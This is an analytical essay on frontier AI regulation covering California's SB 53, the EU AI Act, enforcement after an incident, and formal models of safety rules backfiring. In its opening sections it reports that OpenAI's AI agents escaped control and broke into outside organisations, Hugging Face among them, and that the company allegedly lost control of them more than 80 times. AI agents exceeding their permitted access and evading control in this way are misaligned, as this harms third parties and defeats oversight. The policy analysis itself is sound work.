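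This is close to the loss of control that SB 53's supporters had worried about. At an Assembly hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured, and a model deceiving its developer counts only if it does so outside an evaluation. So the 15-day reporting deadline, which appears in the statutory text on Counsel Stack, a legal database, did not apply.

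The public learned of the attack because OpenAI chose to disclose it. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, could investigate because OpenAI gave them access, and they accepted its conditions. They looked at only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities in May, and they agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the stricter SB 1047, told Mission Local that the earlier bill would have covered the attack. He is not a neutral judge of his own bill, which was vetoed, and nobody can now test the claim. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy think tank Encode AI, makes a more plausible point about audits. SB 1047 would have required a yearly outside audit, and that legal requirement would have made it harder for OpenAI to set the auditor's terms.

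The EU's reporting duty is wider and may have worked better. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, OpenAI notified the EU of the hack under the AI Act. But Gao quotes Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complaining that the EU had found out from a company blog post. Both accounts could be true if the notice came after the post, or if the notice never reached Parliament.

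### Investigations, a lawsuit and no known fines

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the attack in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued the company in November. Bonta accuses OpenAI of knowingly testing dangerous models in a flawed environment and of obstructing his investigation (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026). He also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these allegations.

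On its first page, the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance statutes, which are far older than SB 53. SB 53 could still play a part, because the state can use unfair competition law to enforce other statutes. But the most serious legal action so far against a frontier developer over loss of control rests, at least mainly, on ordinary law about harm that has already happened. This somewhat supports the view that existing law can deal with AI, though less so if the next accident is irreversible.

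The EU has moved more slowly, but it has acted under the AI Act itself. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its enforcement powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests went to more than 30 recipients, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on the Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web. Some concerned safety and others copyright. According to Euronews, as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had broken into outside organisations because it considered the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient.

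These requests are probably the clearest change in behaviour the Act's safety rules have produced. In California, OpenAI could decide what to publish about the attack, but a European regulator has told the company that what it published was not enough.

It is less clear whether the AI Office can go much further. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents at all (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). One likely difficulty is that the Act mainly regulates models on the European market, while the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models inside OpenAI. The office is also small. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If the Spanish figure is right, that is about one person for each company that received a letter.

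The Commission was still at the stage of asking questions on 24 November, when *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that civil society groups were urging EU leaders to support full enforcement. There is no public record of a fine under the Act's general-purpose rules or under SB 53.

### California's second attempt

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence that would help legislators write better rules later. Casper and colleagues recommended this approach.

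In its first year, SB 53 has mostly not given the public new information about AI risks. The evidence that alarmed legislators came from OpenAI's announcement, outside researchers and the press. Officials may have learned much more from SB 53's confidential reports, but the law exempts these from public records requests, according to the copy of the bill hosted by the law firm Sidley. The state does not have to publish its first anonymised summary of incidents until 1 January 2027, according to the National Law Review. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said there that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

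The incidents led to calls for stronger regulation. In August, OpenAI urged California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). On 18 November, Governor Newsom published proposals for independent testing throughout a model's development, wider incident reporting, and state powers to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency and to cap the use of AI to design its own successors. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation in January (Newsroom America, 2026, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*).

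Two years earlier, Newsom had vetoed a bill with compulsory audits and a shutdown requirement. SB 53 may have made the change easier, since amending a law takes less work than writing a new one. But the main cause was probably a serious accident, which California would have had even without SB 53.

### Have ordinary companies avoided the rules?

Some companies keep AI products out of Europe. Meta's licence for Llama 4, an open-weight model from 2025, does not let people who live in the EU or companies based there use the multimodal version, which handles images as well as text. Europeans may still use products that others have built with it. The Chinese technology company Tencent has released some of its Hunyuan models under licences that exclude the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea completely.

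These exclusions are documented, but the AI Act's role in them is mostly inferred. When Meta first held back its multimodal models in 2024, it blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment in Europe. At the time, it was in a dispute with privacy regulators over training AI on Facebook and Instagram posts, a matter of data protection law. Apple delayed its AI features in the EU that same year and blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. Both cases show that European regulation can keep a product from Europeans for a while, but not that rules on catastrophic risk have done so.

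AI products are sometimes unavailable in Europe because of decisions made elsewhere. According to CSIS, the US government issued an export control directive on 12 June 2026 that blocked access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models for anyone who was not a US citizen. A list of AI products missing from Europe that summer would have included both models, and a reader might have wrongly blamed EU regulation.

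There is no documented case of a developer keeping a model below a compute threshold to escape a law. Developers do have an incentive to, since a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP is outside SB 53 altogether, and few companies would announce that this was why they stopped there. Staying below the threshold is less useful in Europe, because the Commission can still designate a model that falls under it. Chip supplies, cost and new training methods also affect how much compute a developer uses, so a cluster of models just under a threshold would suggest avoidance but not prove it.

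Lobbying and litigation are much better documented. OpenAI and Meta lobbied against SB 53, according to McKay. The RAISE Act lost its requirement for outside evaluation after what CSIS calls "fierce opposition", and none of the newer state bills that CSIS compared contains SB 1047's shutdown requirement. At the end of 2025, xAI sued California over a different law that requires companies to disclose training data, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" (quoted in Bloomberg Government, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025).

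This is roughly what to expect from companies with offices, lawyers and a reputation to protect. They lose less by weakening a rule before it passes than by breaking it afterwards, and a weak rule gives them little reason to evade it. The lack of visible evasion so far is therefore poor evidence of how companies would respond to a licence or a ban.

### The federal challenge to state laws

The US government has tried to stop states from writing these laws. In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation but dropped it. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states with "onerous" ones.

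An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The administration needs a court ruling or an act of Congress to do that, so in March 2026 the White House sent Congress recommendations for a light national framework that would override state laws. Congress had not passed such a framework by early December.

The states mostly kept legislating despite the order. Hochul signed the RAISE Act in the same month as the order, and Illinois passed its law the following year. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, counted three states with frontier AI laws by October. The order may still have had some effect, because legislators who expect a federal lawsuit have a reason to write milder bills. That could explain the cuts to the RAISE Act, but ordinary industry lobbying could explain them just as well.

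The administration's position shifted after April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos because of its ability to find software vulnerabilities. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, talked of releasing such models only "after they've been proven safe", which is close to the Wingspread burden of proof. The order that followed in June was much weaker, creating a voluntary scheme in which companies can give the government access to models before release. CSIS reports that the government's testing centre now has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. An administration that opposes precautionary regulation has thus arranged early testing of most leading American models, although any company could presumably stop cooperating.

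### What compliance records leave out

SB 53 has been in force for eleven months and the Commission has had its enforcement powers for four, so it is too early to judge either. Some gaps in the evidence will remain even when the laws are older.

Incident counts are hard to interpret. Suppose one company's agents escape 100 times in a year and its monitors catch 80 of the escapes, while another's escape 200 times and its monitors catch 10. If both report honestly, the second company looks eight times safer, although its agents escaped twice as often. California will anonymise its first summary, which will make it even harder to tell good behaviour from poor monitoring. OpenAI's 80 losses of control are alarming, but nobody can say whether that number is high for the industry.

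The laws also mostly require disclosure, so even perfect compliance would be weak evidence of what would happen under stricter rules. A company that willingly publishes a framework might hide a training run if the run were a crime.

Malicious developers are missing from the data. Someone who repeats the $200 experiment described earlier, removing the safeguards from a downloaded model, falls far below SB 53's thresholds of $500 million in revenue and 10^26 FLOP, so the law does not require a framework or incident reports from them. If California's January summary lists very few incidents, that will not be evidence that such people are rare or that the law has deterred any of them.

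## How could a rule make bad actors behave worse?

No government has yet enforced a licence or a ban on frontier AI, so the claim that strict rules would backfire rests mostly on reasoning about incentives. One good argument is that a company expecting punishment for training a model has a reason to train it in secret, and fewer people will then check whether the model is safe. But critics often mix this argument with two others that need different evidence.

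### Futility, displacement and perversity

In the lecture *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric* (1988), later expanded into the book *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), the economist Hirschman identified three arguments that opponents of reform had used since the French Revolution. The perversity argument is that a reform will produce the opposite of what its supporters want. The futility argument is that it will change nothing important, and the jeopardy argument is that it will endanger something valuable that earlier reforms achieved. The objection that a worldwide AI ban would need a tyrannical world government to enforce it is a jeopardy argument.

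Displacement, which is not on Hirschman's list, can have a perverse result, a more dangerous world, even if no one behaves worse. Suppose a government bans training above some compute threshold in an industry with one careful company and one reckless one. If the reckless company carries on as before, the ban is futile for that company. Displacement happens if the careful company stops and its customers and engineers move to the reckless one, which grows without becoming more careless. The American Enterprise Institute raised this kind of objection when it warned that a one-sided moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China" (quoted in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, 2026).

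Suppose the reckless company used to let outsiders test its models, but the rule leads it to stop because a tester might report it. The rule has then created a perverse incentive in the strict sense. To show that a rule has done this, a critic has to name a safe practice that the developer gave up because of the rule, and most versions of the argument don't name one.

Hirschman observed that it is hard to argue both that a reform will change nothing (futility) and that it will make matters worse (perversity). Different critics therefore tend to make the two arguments. In the AI debate the same critic often makes both, which is consistent only if the arguments apply to different people. For example, a ban might not change a terrorist's plans but might drive a reckless company into secrecy.

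Hirschman also thought that true perversity was much rarer than critics claimed. Compulsory seat belts may make some drivers less careful and so cause a few accidents, but they are unlikely to raise the total number of deaths. In Colombia, most local accounts held that a 1936 law meant to turn tenants into landowners had led landowners to evict them instead. Hirschman studied the record and concluded that the law had done several useful things and that its reputation was undeserved.

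His explanation was that governments make policy in small, repeated steps, so they have a good chance of noticing a perverse effect and correcting it. This is more reassuring about incident-reporting rules, which a legislature can amend every year, than about a ban on superintelligence, because the first sign that the ban had backfired might be a catastrophe.

*The rhetoric of reaction redux* (2022) similarly found that, in more recent debates, evidence sometimes supports the three arguments but people often make them without any. Perverse effects can occur in theory, as in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), a formal model in which weak rules on the wrong companies reduce safety.

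### How the objections entered the AI debate

The main objections predate the current AI industry. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) surveyed proposals for dealing with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human performance in a wide range of fields. They reported the worry that limits in one country would make others speed up, because the first country to build AGI could gain an immense military and economic advantage. One writer they covered argued that outlawing a technology only moves it abroad. Sotala and Yampolskiy added that developers who see the rules as an annoying hindrance may follow the wording while ignoring the purpose.

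Sotala and Yampolskiy nevertheless supported regulation in general. They considered an arms race one of the worst possible outcomes and pointed out that countries had regulated many other technologies internationally. But they rejected relinquishment, or giving up AGI research altogether, because they knew of no case in which people had permanently given up a technology with so many uses.

*Should we postpone AGI until we reach safety?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a disagreement between its author, who favoured postponement, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now heads the AI Futures Project. Kokotajlo objected that calls for postponement would alienate AI researchers from people working on safety, that useful regulations would be very hard to pass, and that better computer chips would accumulate during the delay and make later progress dangerously fast.

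None of these objections is about bad actors. Other people raised the displacement objection, which is that delaying only the most safety-conscious developers could make everyone less safe. The post's author replied that a treaty should cover every country likely to build AGI. This answer is reasonable in principle, but by giving it the author concedes that a rule in one country might do harm.

Nora Belrose made a fuller case in the 2023 essay *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*. Belrose assumed that a pause would cover one or more Western countries and not the whole world, and predicted that:

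- illegal laboratories would appear in those countries, train their models on hardware abroad, and take less care than legal ones;
- the least safety-conscious researchers would join foreign laboratories, often working remotely without leaving home;
- governments outside the pause would invest heavily to get ahead while they could;
- legal laboratories would exploit loopholes in the definition of a frontier model.

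The first prediction is a case of perverse incentives if the people in illegal laboratories would otherwise have worked more carefully in legal ones. The second and third are cases of displacement. The fourth is closer to futility, because a laboratory that finds a loophole carries on much as before.

Belrose also argued that a pause would damage research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what their developers intend, because researchers could test their ideas only on GPT-4, then the leading model, or on weaker ones. Belrose wrote that before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, the field had no general-purpose model to study and produced mostly theory, much of it misleading. If this is right, it is a serious drawback of a pause, but a separate issue from how bad actors behave. The comparison is also imperfect, because researchers in 2019 had almost nothing to experiment on, whereas during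 a pause they could keep studying every existing model.

Belrose admitted that some of these predictions were likely to be wrong. They are all plausible, but the case against a pause depends on how large each effect would be, and the essay gives little idea of this.

Kokotajlo has since moved toward the opposite view. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in 2026, recommends that the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. In the project's scenario, it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. The plan includes a temporary pause on frontier research, according to Semafor. One possible reason for the change appears in an earlier AI Futures Project essay, *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (April 2025). Kokotajlo wrote there that he used to think public announcements of AGI milestones would make rivals race harder, but now expected rivals to race about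 as hard as they could either way.

The same reasoning applies to most perverse incentives. A rule can make a developer more secretive or hasty only if the developer is not already as secretive and hasty as possible, so a rule can do less to worsen the behavior of developers who are already reckless.

### Hiding from the regulator

Hiding is dangerous mainly because it reduces the number of people who can spot a mistake. In a secret AGI project, Kokotajlo expects a few dozen people to decide whether the system is trustworthy, and a similarly small group of company leaders and government officials to decide which warnings to take seriously. During the Manhattan Project, some physicists worried that the first atomic bomb test would ignite the atmosphere. Their colleagues correctly calculated that it would not, but hardly anyone outside the project could have caught an error.

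The Manhattan Project also shows how fear of being stopped can encourage secrecy. According to Kokotajlo, its leaders hid it from Congress partly because they feared that Congress would cut off its funding. They managed to keep it secret from Congress, but not from the Soviet Union. An AI company that feared a ban might similarly hide its progress from the public in its own country while foreign spies followed it.

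A commenter on the LessWrong post added that under secrecy, the first developer to go ahead will probably be the least cautious, because cautious developers may notice a danger on their own and hold back. Related proposals face the same problem. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) lists underground research with lower safety standards among the arguments against a moratorium on digital minds. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues for a treaty but concedes that secret state facilities could undermine it.

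The argument assumes that developers would be fairly open without the rule, which is doubtful. Kokotajlo guessed in 2025 that companies typically announced a new capability three to nine months after they first had it. He expected the gap to grow as they used AI to automate their research, because they would fear competitors and a public backlash as well as the government. If he is right, developers would keep much of this secrecy even without a ban.

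The argument that rules push companies to hide their work is much stronger against bans, and against licences that a company expects to be refused, than against the disclosure laws that California and New York have passed. Kokotajlo, for example, wants companies to publish the scores of their best internal models once these reach a set level, and to give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to models that the company is still using internally. A company that reports honestly under a disclosure rule like this can keep its model, whereas under a ban, honest reporting ends the project.

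Whistleblower protection is the natural remedy for hidden projects, because they still need staff. Suppose a project has 100 people, each with a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is about 63%. If legal protection raises each person's chance to 3%, the overall chance rises to about 95%. But AI may let much smaller teams do the same work, and with ten people at 3% each, the overall chance is only about 26%. So whistleblower protection would be most useful now, while frontier projects still employ many people.

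### Rushing to beat a deadline

A developer can avoid some rules by finishing its work before they take effect. American landowners have done something similar by cutting down trees before wildlife protections could apply to their land.

Suppose a company needs ten months to train a model and plans another four to test it. The legislature passes a law that, starting in twelve months, will require a licence for any model not already on sale. The company can avoid the licence by cutting its testing from four months to two, so a law meant to make companies more careful gives this one a reason to test less.

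The company gains from rushing only because the law gives it a year's notice and exempts models already on sale. It would gain nothing by dropping two months of tests if the law started in a month or also covered older models. A government shouldn't punish a company for a release that was legal at the time, but it can require the company to test the model to keep selling it.

The drawback of an early starting date is that companies need time to understand a new law and regulators need time to hire. The European Commission had to wait a year before it could enforce its rules on general-purpose models, and even then it had only a small team to evaluate the models. A legislature could ban the release of untested models at once and require the paperwork later.

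None of this helps with open-weight models. If a company publishes a model's parameters the day before a ban, a later testing requirement can't recall them. Legislators considering strict limits on open-weight releases therefore have the most reason to keep the notice period short.

Countries might rush as well. One commenter on the LessWrong post argued that a treaty could speed up both governments that suspect others of cheating, which would want to keep up, and governments that trust the others, which would see a chance to get ahead. Another pointed out that the reward for breaking a treaty is greatest when everyone else obeys it. A third worried that warnings about the power of AGI would encourage governments to pursue it. That last argument is much weaker now that an American president says openly that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", because rival governments would learn little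 new from a ban.

### Moving to a laxer country

*To Build or Not to Build?* (2026), a survey of why organisations abandon AI systems, uses the term "regulatory flight" for decisions not to develop technology in regions with stricter rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a similar warning from OpenAI that "regulatory arbitrage" will drive AI development to places with minimal oversight. The paper treats such warnings sceptically and calls the idea of a Chinese "wild west" in AI largely a myth. A company also has an obvious interest in telling legislators that it might leave.

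A company benefits from relocating only if it can move cheaply and the rule no longer applies to it afterward. The first condition may be easier to meet in AI than in most industries, because a team can stay where it is and train its model on rented computers in another country. The second depends on how the rule is designed. A ban on training within a country doesn't cover training abroad. The EU's AI Act, however, mainly applies to models on the European market, so a company that moved from Paris to Dubai would still have to comply unless it gave up its European customers. Meta and Tencent have withheld some models from Europe, but that is different from relocating their laboratories.

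A rule that applies only when a model enters the market may not cover one that the developer uses only internally. A laboratory could train a model abroad, use it to speed up its own research for a year, and follow European rules only when it had a product to sell there. To close this gap, a government would need a treaty or some control over the supply of chips.

It is also unclear how often relocation makes anyone behave worse. If a company moves and drops tests it ran only because the law required them, it behaves as it would have without the law, so the law has failed but hasn't made the company worse. The company becomes more dangerous only if it loses something in the move that it would otherwise have kept, such as outside testers, strong security, or safety-minded employees who refuse to go. Belrose's prediction about which researchers would leave points to a real risk of this kind,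 because the people most willing to work for an unregulated laboratory may well be those who care least about safety.

### Choosing not to know

If a company tests its model and finds a danger, the record can later hurt it in court. *Operational Agency* (2026) notes that American courts accept a company's internal safety reports as evidence that it knew of a risk or could have foreseen it. A company that never ran the test has no such report. Casper and colleagues call this a perverse incentive to suppress records of danger, and it explains the legal advice, described earlier, against writing dangers down.

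*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes the same problem in insurance against cyberattacks. After an attack, insurers and their customers may prefer to bring in a lawyer to limit their liability rather than an engineer to find out what went wrong. They then keep the findings secret, so other companies don't learn from them.

This is probably the best supported of the five mechanisms, because lawyers openly give the advice and it has parallels in other industries. But it is an odd argument against precaution, because the incentive comes mostly from ordinary liability law. Under that law, courts deal with harm after it happens, which is the approach many opponents of precautionary rules prefer. A legal duty to test and keep records works against the incentive, because a company that avoided knowledge would break the law. Casper and colleagues recommend such a duty, provided that courts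 and the public can examine the records.

Ordinary law does not always reward ignorance either. *Operational Agency* cites the rule that once radio receivers were available, tugboat operators had a duty to monitor weather warnings, even if other operators did not. The paper uses this comparison to argue that AI developers must act on the safety logs they have. The tugboat rule goes further, because it also required operators to obtain the warnings. A court that followed it could hold a developer responsible for failing to run a standard test.

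*The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) proposes a rule that would penalise ignorance even more heavily. A developer that keeps its methods private would have to prove that its model did not cause a reported harm, while one that registers its methods with a public authority would instead have to meet a recognised standard. This would give companies a strong reason to register and keep good records. But it could be unfair, since an honest developer may be unable to prove that its model played no part in, say, a fraud involving several AI systems.

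A government can also reduce the legal risk a company takes when it looks for its own problems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes safe harbours under which a company that finds a violation through systematic audits, reports it promptly and fixes it can receive a lower penalty or none. Serious violations and bad faith would be exceptions. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that governments also accept voluntary, anonymised incident reports. It warns against giving companies blanket immunity for passing a certification, because this would remove their reason to look for problems the certification did not cover.

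*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) uses the same term to mean something different: a legal protection for outside researchers who test AI models in the public interest. More than 350 researchers and advocates asked for one in March 2024. The two kinds complement each other, because a company has less to gain from avoiding a test if independent researchers are free to run it.

California has so far followed only part of this advice. According to *The Conscience Fallacy*, the state penalises companies for failing to report a critical incident but creates no new liability for the harm itself, so a company that reports one is not automatically penalised. But prosecutors can still use what a company knows in cases under older laws. If OpenAI's alleged admission of more than 80 losses of control becomes central to California's lawsuit, lawyers at other companies may conclude that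 it is safer not to count such incidents.

### When every violation costs the same

The last way a rule can make bad actors behave worse is by punishing minor offenses as severely as serious ones. Someone who has already committed a minor offense then faces no extra penalty for committing a serious one. Economists call the deterrent effect of a higher penalty for a worse crime marginal deterrence, and trace the idea to Stigler (1970), *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*. Stigler wrote that if a thief loses a hand for taking $5, the thief might as well take $5,000.

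There is some evidence that offenders respond to how steeply punishment rises with the severity of the crime. *Marginal Deterrence at Work* (Crino, Immordino and Piccolo, 2017) used data on inmates of American prisons and found that steeper scales were associated with less severe crimes. The link could have other causes, and most prisoners have little in common with an AI company. But companies may respond more strongly, since they employ people to weigh legal risks against profits.

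An invented example shows how a flat penalty could affect safety work. A government bans a type of AI project and sets the fine at $100 million. A developer who builds the project anyway earns $V million. Safety work would earn the developer an extra $5 million after costs, because the product would be more reliable. But safety work takes more staff, more computing and perhaps outside help, so it raises the chance of getting caught from 0.3 to 0.5.

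Without safety work, the developer expects to gain V − 0.3 × 100, or V − 30. With safety work, the expected gain is V + 5 − 0.5 × 100, or V − 45. Anyone who breaks the ban will therefore skip the safety work, even though it would have been profitable if the project were legal. If V is 25, the developer expects to lose money either way, so the ban stops the project. If V is 40, the developer expects to gain 10 by building without safety work, so the ban makes the project more dangerous.

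Now suppose the government cuts the fine to 40 for violators who did the safety work. With safety work, the expected gain becomes V + 5 − 0.5 × 40, or V − 15. The developer with V = 40 now does the safety work, because a gain of 25 is better than a gain of 10. But the developer with V = 25, whom the flat fine had deterred, can now gain 10 and also goes ahead. The lower fine improves conduct but weakens deterrence, so it is worthwhile only if two careful projects are less dangerous than one careless one. If the projects are alike, the safety work has to remove more than half of the danger from each.

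A smaller discount would work better in this case. Safety work becomes the better choice once the reduced fine falls below 70. At 69, the developer with V = 40 does the safety work and the one with V = 25 stays out. The government could also keep the fine at 100 for careful violators and raise it to 160 for careless ones, which would deter both projects. Protecting whistleblowers would also deter both if it raised the chance of catching a careless project to 0.5.

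| Rule | Project worth 25 | Project worth 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine of 100 for everyone | Not built | Built without safety work |
| Fine of 40 with safety work, 100 without | Built with safety work | Built with safety work |
| Fine of 69 with safety work, 100 without | Not built | Built with safety work |
| Fine of 100 with safety work, 160 without | Not built | Not built |
| Fine of 100 for everyone, and careless projects as easy to catch as careful ones | Not built | Not built |

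No real regulator would know these figures well enough to choose 69. In general, it is better to raise the penalty for careless violators than to lower it for careful ones, but often the penalty can't go any higher. A company with assets of 100 cannot pay a fine of 160, and a state cannot execute a murderer twice. Once every violation carries the highest possible penalty, a regulator can punish careless violators more than careful ones only by lowering the penalty for the careful ones.

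The "corporate death penalty" in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act comes close to creating this problem. A company that expects forced dissolution for any violation has nothing more to lose by skipping its safety tests. Its executives may still have something to lose, because the bill's prison terms run up to 20 years and a judge could give a shorter sentence to someone who took precautions. The life sentence in ControlAI's British draft is also a maximum, so a judge could be lenient there too. But the prospect of leniency affects developers' choices only if they know about it beforehand. Legislators could address this by stating in the law that safety work and early disclosure reduce the sentence.

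Current laws have the opposite weakness. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is too small to push a large company underground, and probably too small to deter it. Hawaii's failed bill would have counted each day of a violation as a separate offence, so the penalty would have grown over time and given violators a continuing reason to stop.

*Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law* (Mookherjee and Png, 1994) adds that it can be best to leave very minor acts legal, and that penalties for the less harmful offences should rise more slowly than the harm. In AI law, a compute threshold similarly exempts small projects. A government that punished every hobbyist heavily would have less room to punish dangerous projects more severely.

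### Developers who want to cause harm

Most of these mechanisms work by giving a developer a reason to abandon a safer practice. They apply best to reckless companies, which do some testing and could do less. A malicious developer who strips the safeguards from a downloaded model has no safety tests to drop or outside reviewers to shut out, and would welcome evidence that the model is dangerous. Such a developer also gains little by moving abroad, because the work needs only modest computing power and is easy to hide at home. For malicious developers, the better objection to a rule is usually that it would not stop them.

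A rule could make some bad actors behave worse. A government building an AI cyberweapon has reasons to test whether it can control the weapon, because it wants to hit an enemy's power grid and not its own hospitals. If a treaty forced the project into a smaller, more secret unit, that unit might test less, making an accident more likely. Someone planning an attack may also save copies of open-weight models before a restriction starts, but this takes so little effort that many such people would probably do it even if no restriction were coming.

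Stigler's point applies to malicious people in its original form. If removing a model's safeguards carried as long a sentence as using the model to attack a water supply, a person who had removed them would have less reason to stop before the attack. The law should therefore punish carrying out an attack much more severely than preparing one, and it could offer leniency to people who give up their plans and inform the police. Malicious people should not get the discount for safety work, because testing a weapon well does not make it safer for its victims.

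The LessWrong author doubted that criminals could build AGI, because even well-funded legal laboratories were finding it hard. That seems right about training a frontier model from scratch, but malicious developers can use what others have built. A rule could therefore make them more dangerous without changing their behaviour, by changing what reckless developers release. For example, a company that expects a regulator to refuse it a licence might publish its best model's parameters on the last day that this is legal, and anyone who wanted to cause harm could download them.

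## When do formal models predict that safety rules backfire?

The main result of the best-developed model on the subject is that a safety rule can make AI less safe even if every company obeys it. In that model, a weak legal minimum applies to the company that finishes a product but not to the company that built the underlying AI. Other models suggest that rules can also backfire when they slow only the leader of a race, or when a government pays inspectors only for the violations they catch. All of these models leave out most of what a real company has to consider, so they can show that a rule might backfire but not how often one would.

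### Two companies and one product

Benjamin Laufer, Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari set out the model in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, a 2025 preprint that the journal PNAS published in revised form in July 2026. One company, the general developer, builds a general-purpose AI model, and another, the specialist, adapts it for a particular use. In an article for Fast Company Middle East, Laufer gives the example of a specialist that builds an application for clinical notes.

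In the simplest version, the two companies decide only how much to invest in safety:

- The general developer goes first and brings the product to a safety level of b0, at a cost of c0 × b0².
- The specialist then raises the level to b1, at a cost of c1 × (b1 − b0)².
- Customers pay r × b1 in total, so a safer product earns more. The general developer gets a share d of this revenue and the specialist gets the rest, 1 − d.

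Because of the squares, each extra unit of safety costs more than the last. The specialist keeps adding safety until the next unit would cost more than it earns, which happens once it has added (1 − d) × r / (2 × c1). This amount is the same whatever the general developer has done. The general developer can therefore count on it, and by the same reasoning invests d × r / (2 × c0) itself. Without any rule, the final level of safety is:

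b1 = d × r / (2 × c0) + (1 − d) × r / (2 × c1)

Suppose the companies split the revenue equally (d = 0.5), r is 4, and c0 and c1 are both 1. Each company then adds 1 unit of safety, so the product's safety reaches 2. Revenue is 8. Each company receives 4, spends 1 and makes a profit of 3.

Suppose a new law forbids the specialist to sell a product with a safety level below 1.8. The product is already at 2. But if the general developer does no safety work, the specialist has to add all 1.8 units itself or leave the market. Staying would earn it 0.5 × 4 × 1.8 − 1.8², or 0.36, which is much less than its old profit of 3 but more than it would earn by leaving, so it stays. The general developer then collects 3.6 and spends nothing, which beats its old profit of 3. It therefore stops investing, and safety falls from 2 to 1.8.

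The general developer earns twice the legal minimum if it does no safety work, so stopping that work is more profitable whenever the minimum is above 1.5. If the minimum is lower, the general developer carries on and safety stays at 2. If the minimum is above 2, the specialist would lose money by doing all the work, so the general developer has to contribute something to keep the specialist in business, and the product ends up safer than without the law. The law therefore backfires only if the minimum is between 1.5 and 2.

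| Legal minimum | General developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | General developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.8 for the specialist | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.36 |
| 1 for the general developer, 1.8 for the specialist | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.2 for the general developer | 1.2 | 1 | 2.2 | 2.96 | 3.4 |
| 2.5 for the specialist | 0.26 | 2.24 | 2.5 | 4.93 | 0 |
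| 2 for the general developer, 4 for the specialist | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Adding a minimum of 1 for the general developer restores the original level of safety, because the general developer can no longer leave safety entirely to the specialist. In this example, any minimum above about 0.78 would be enough, because cutting back to that minimum would save the general developer less than the revenue it would lose.

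The last row of the table shows that a strict rule can benefit everyone in the model. Each company pays the full cost of its own safety work but receives only half of the extra revenue, so both do too little. Each would do more if it could trust the other to do the same, and the rule makes that trust unnecessary. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may be why some companies ask for regulation.

A strict minimum for the specialist alone also improves safety, but it can eliminate the specialist's profit. In the worked example, a minimum above 8 would keep the product off the market.

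### What changes when the companies bargain

The worked example fixes the revenue split at half. In their first proof, Laufer and colleagues instead let the companies agree on a split after hearing about the law, and assume the companies choose the split that maximises their combined profit. Laufer and colleagues set r, c0 and c1 to 1, which gives a safety level of 0.5 without a rule, and then impose a minimum of 0.49 on the specialist.

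Safety still falls, to 0.49, but the general developer keeps investing. It contributes 0.245, compared with 0.25 before, and takes 351/400 of the revenue, or about 88%. Safety work gets more expensive as one company does more of it, so the companies earn the most in total when each does half. But the general developer would do none if it could rely on the specialist. To prevent this, the specialist's share of the revenue must be so small that the specialist would abandon the product unless the general developer did its half.

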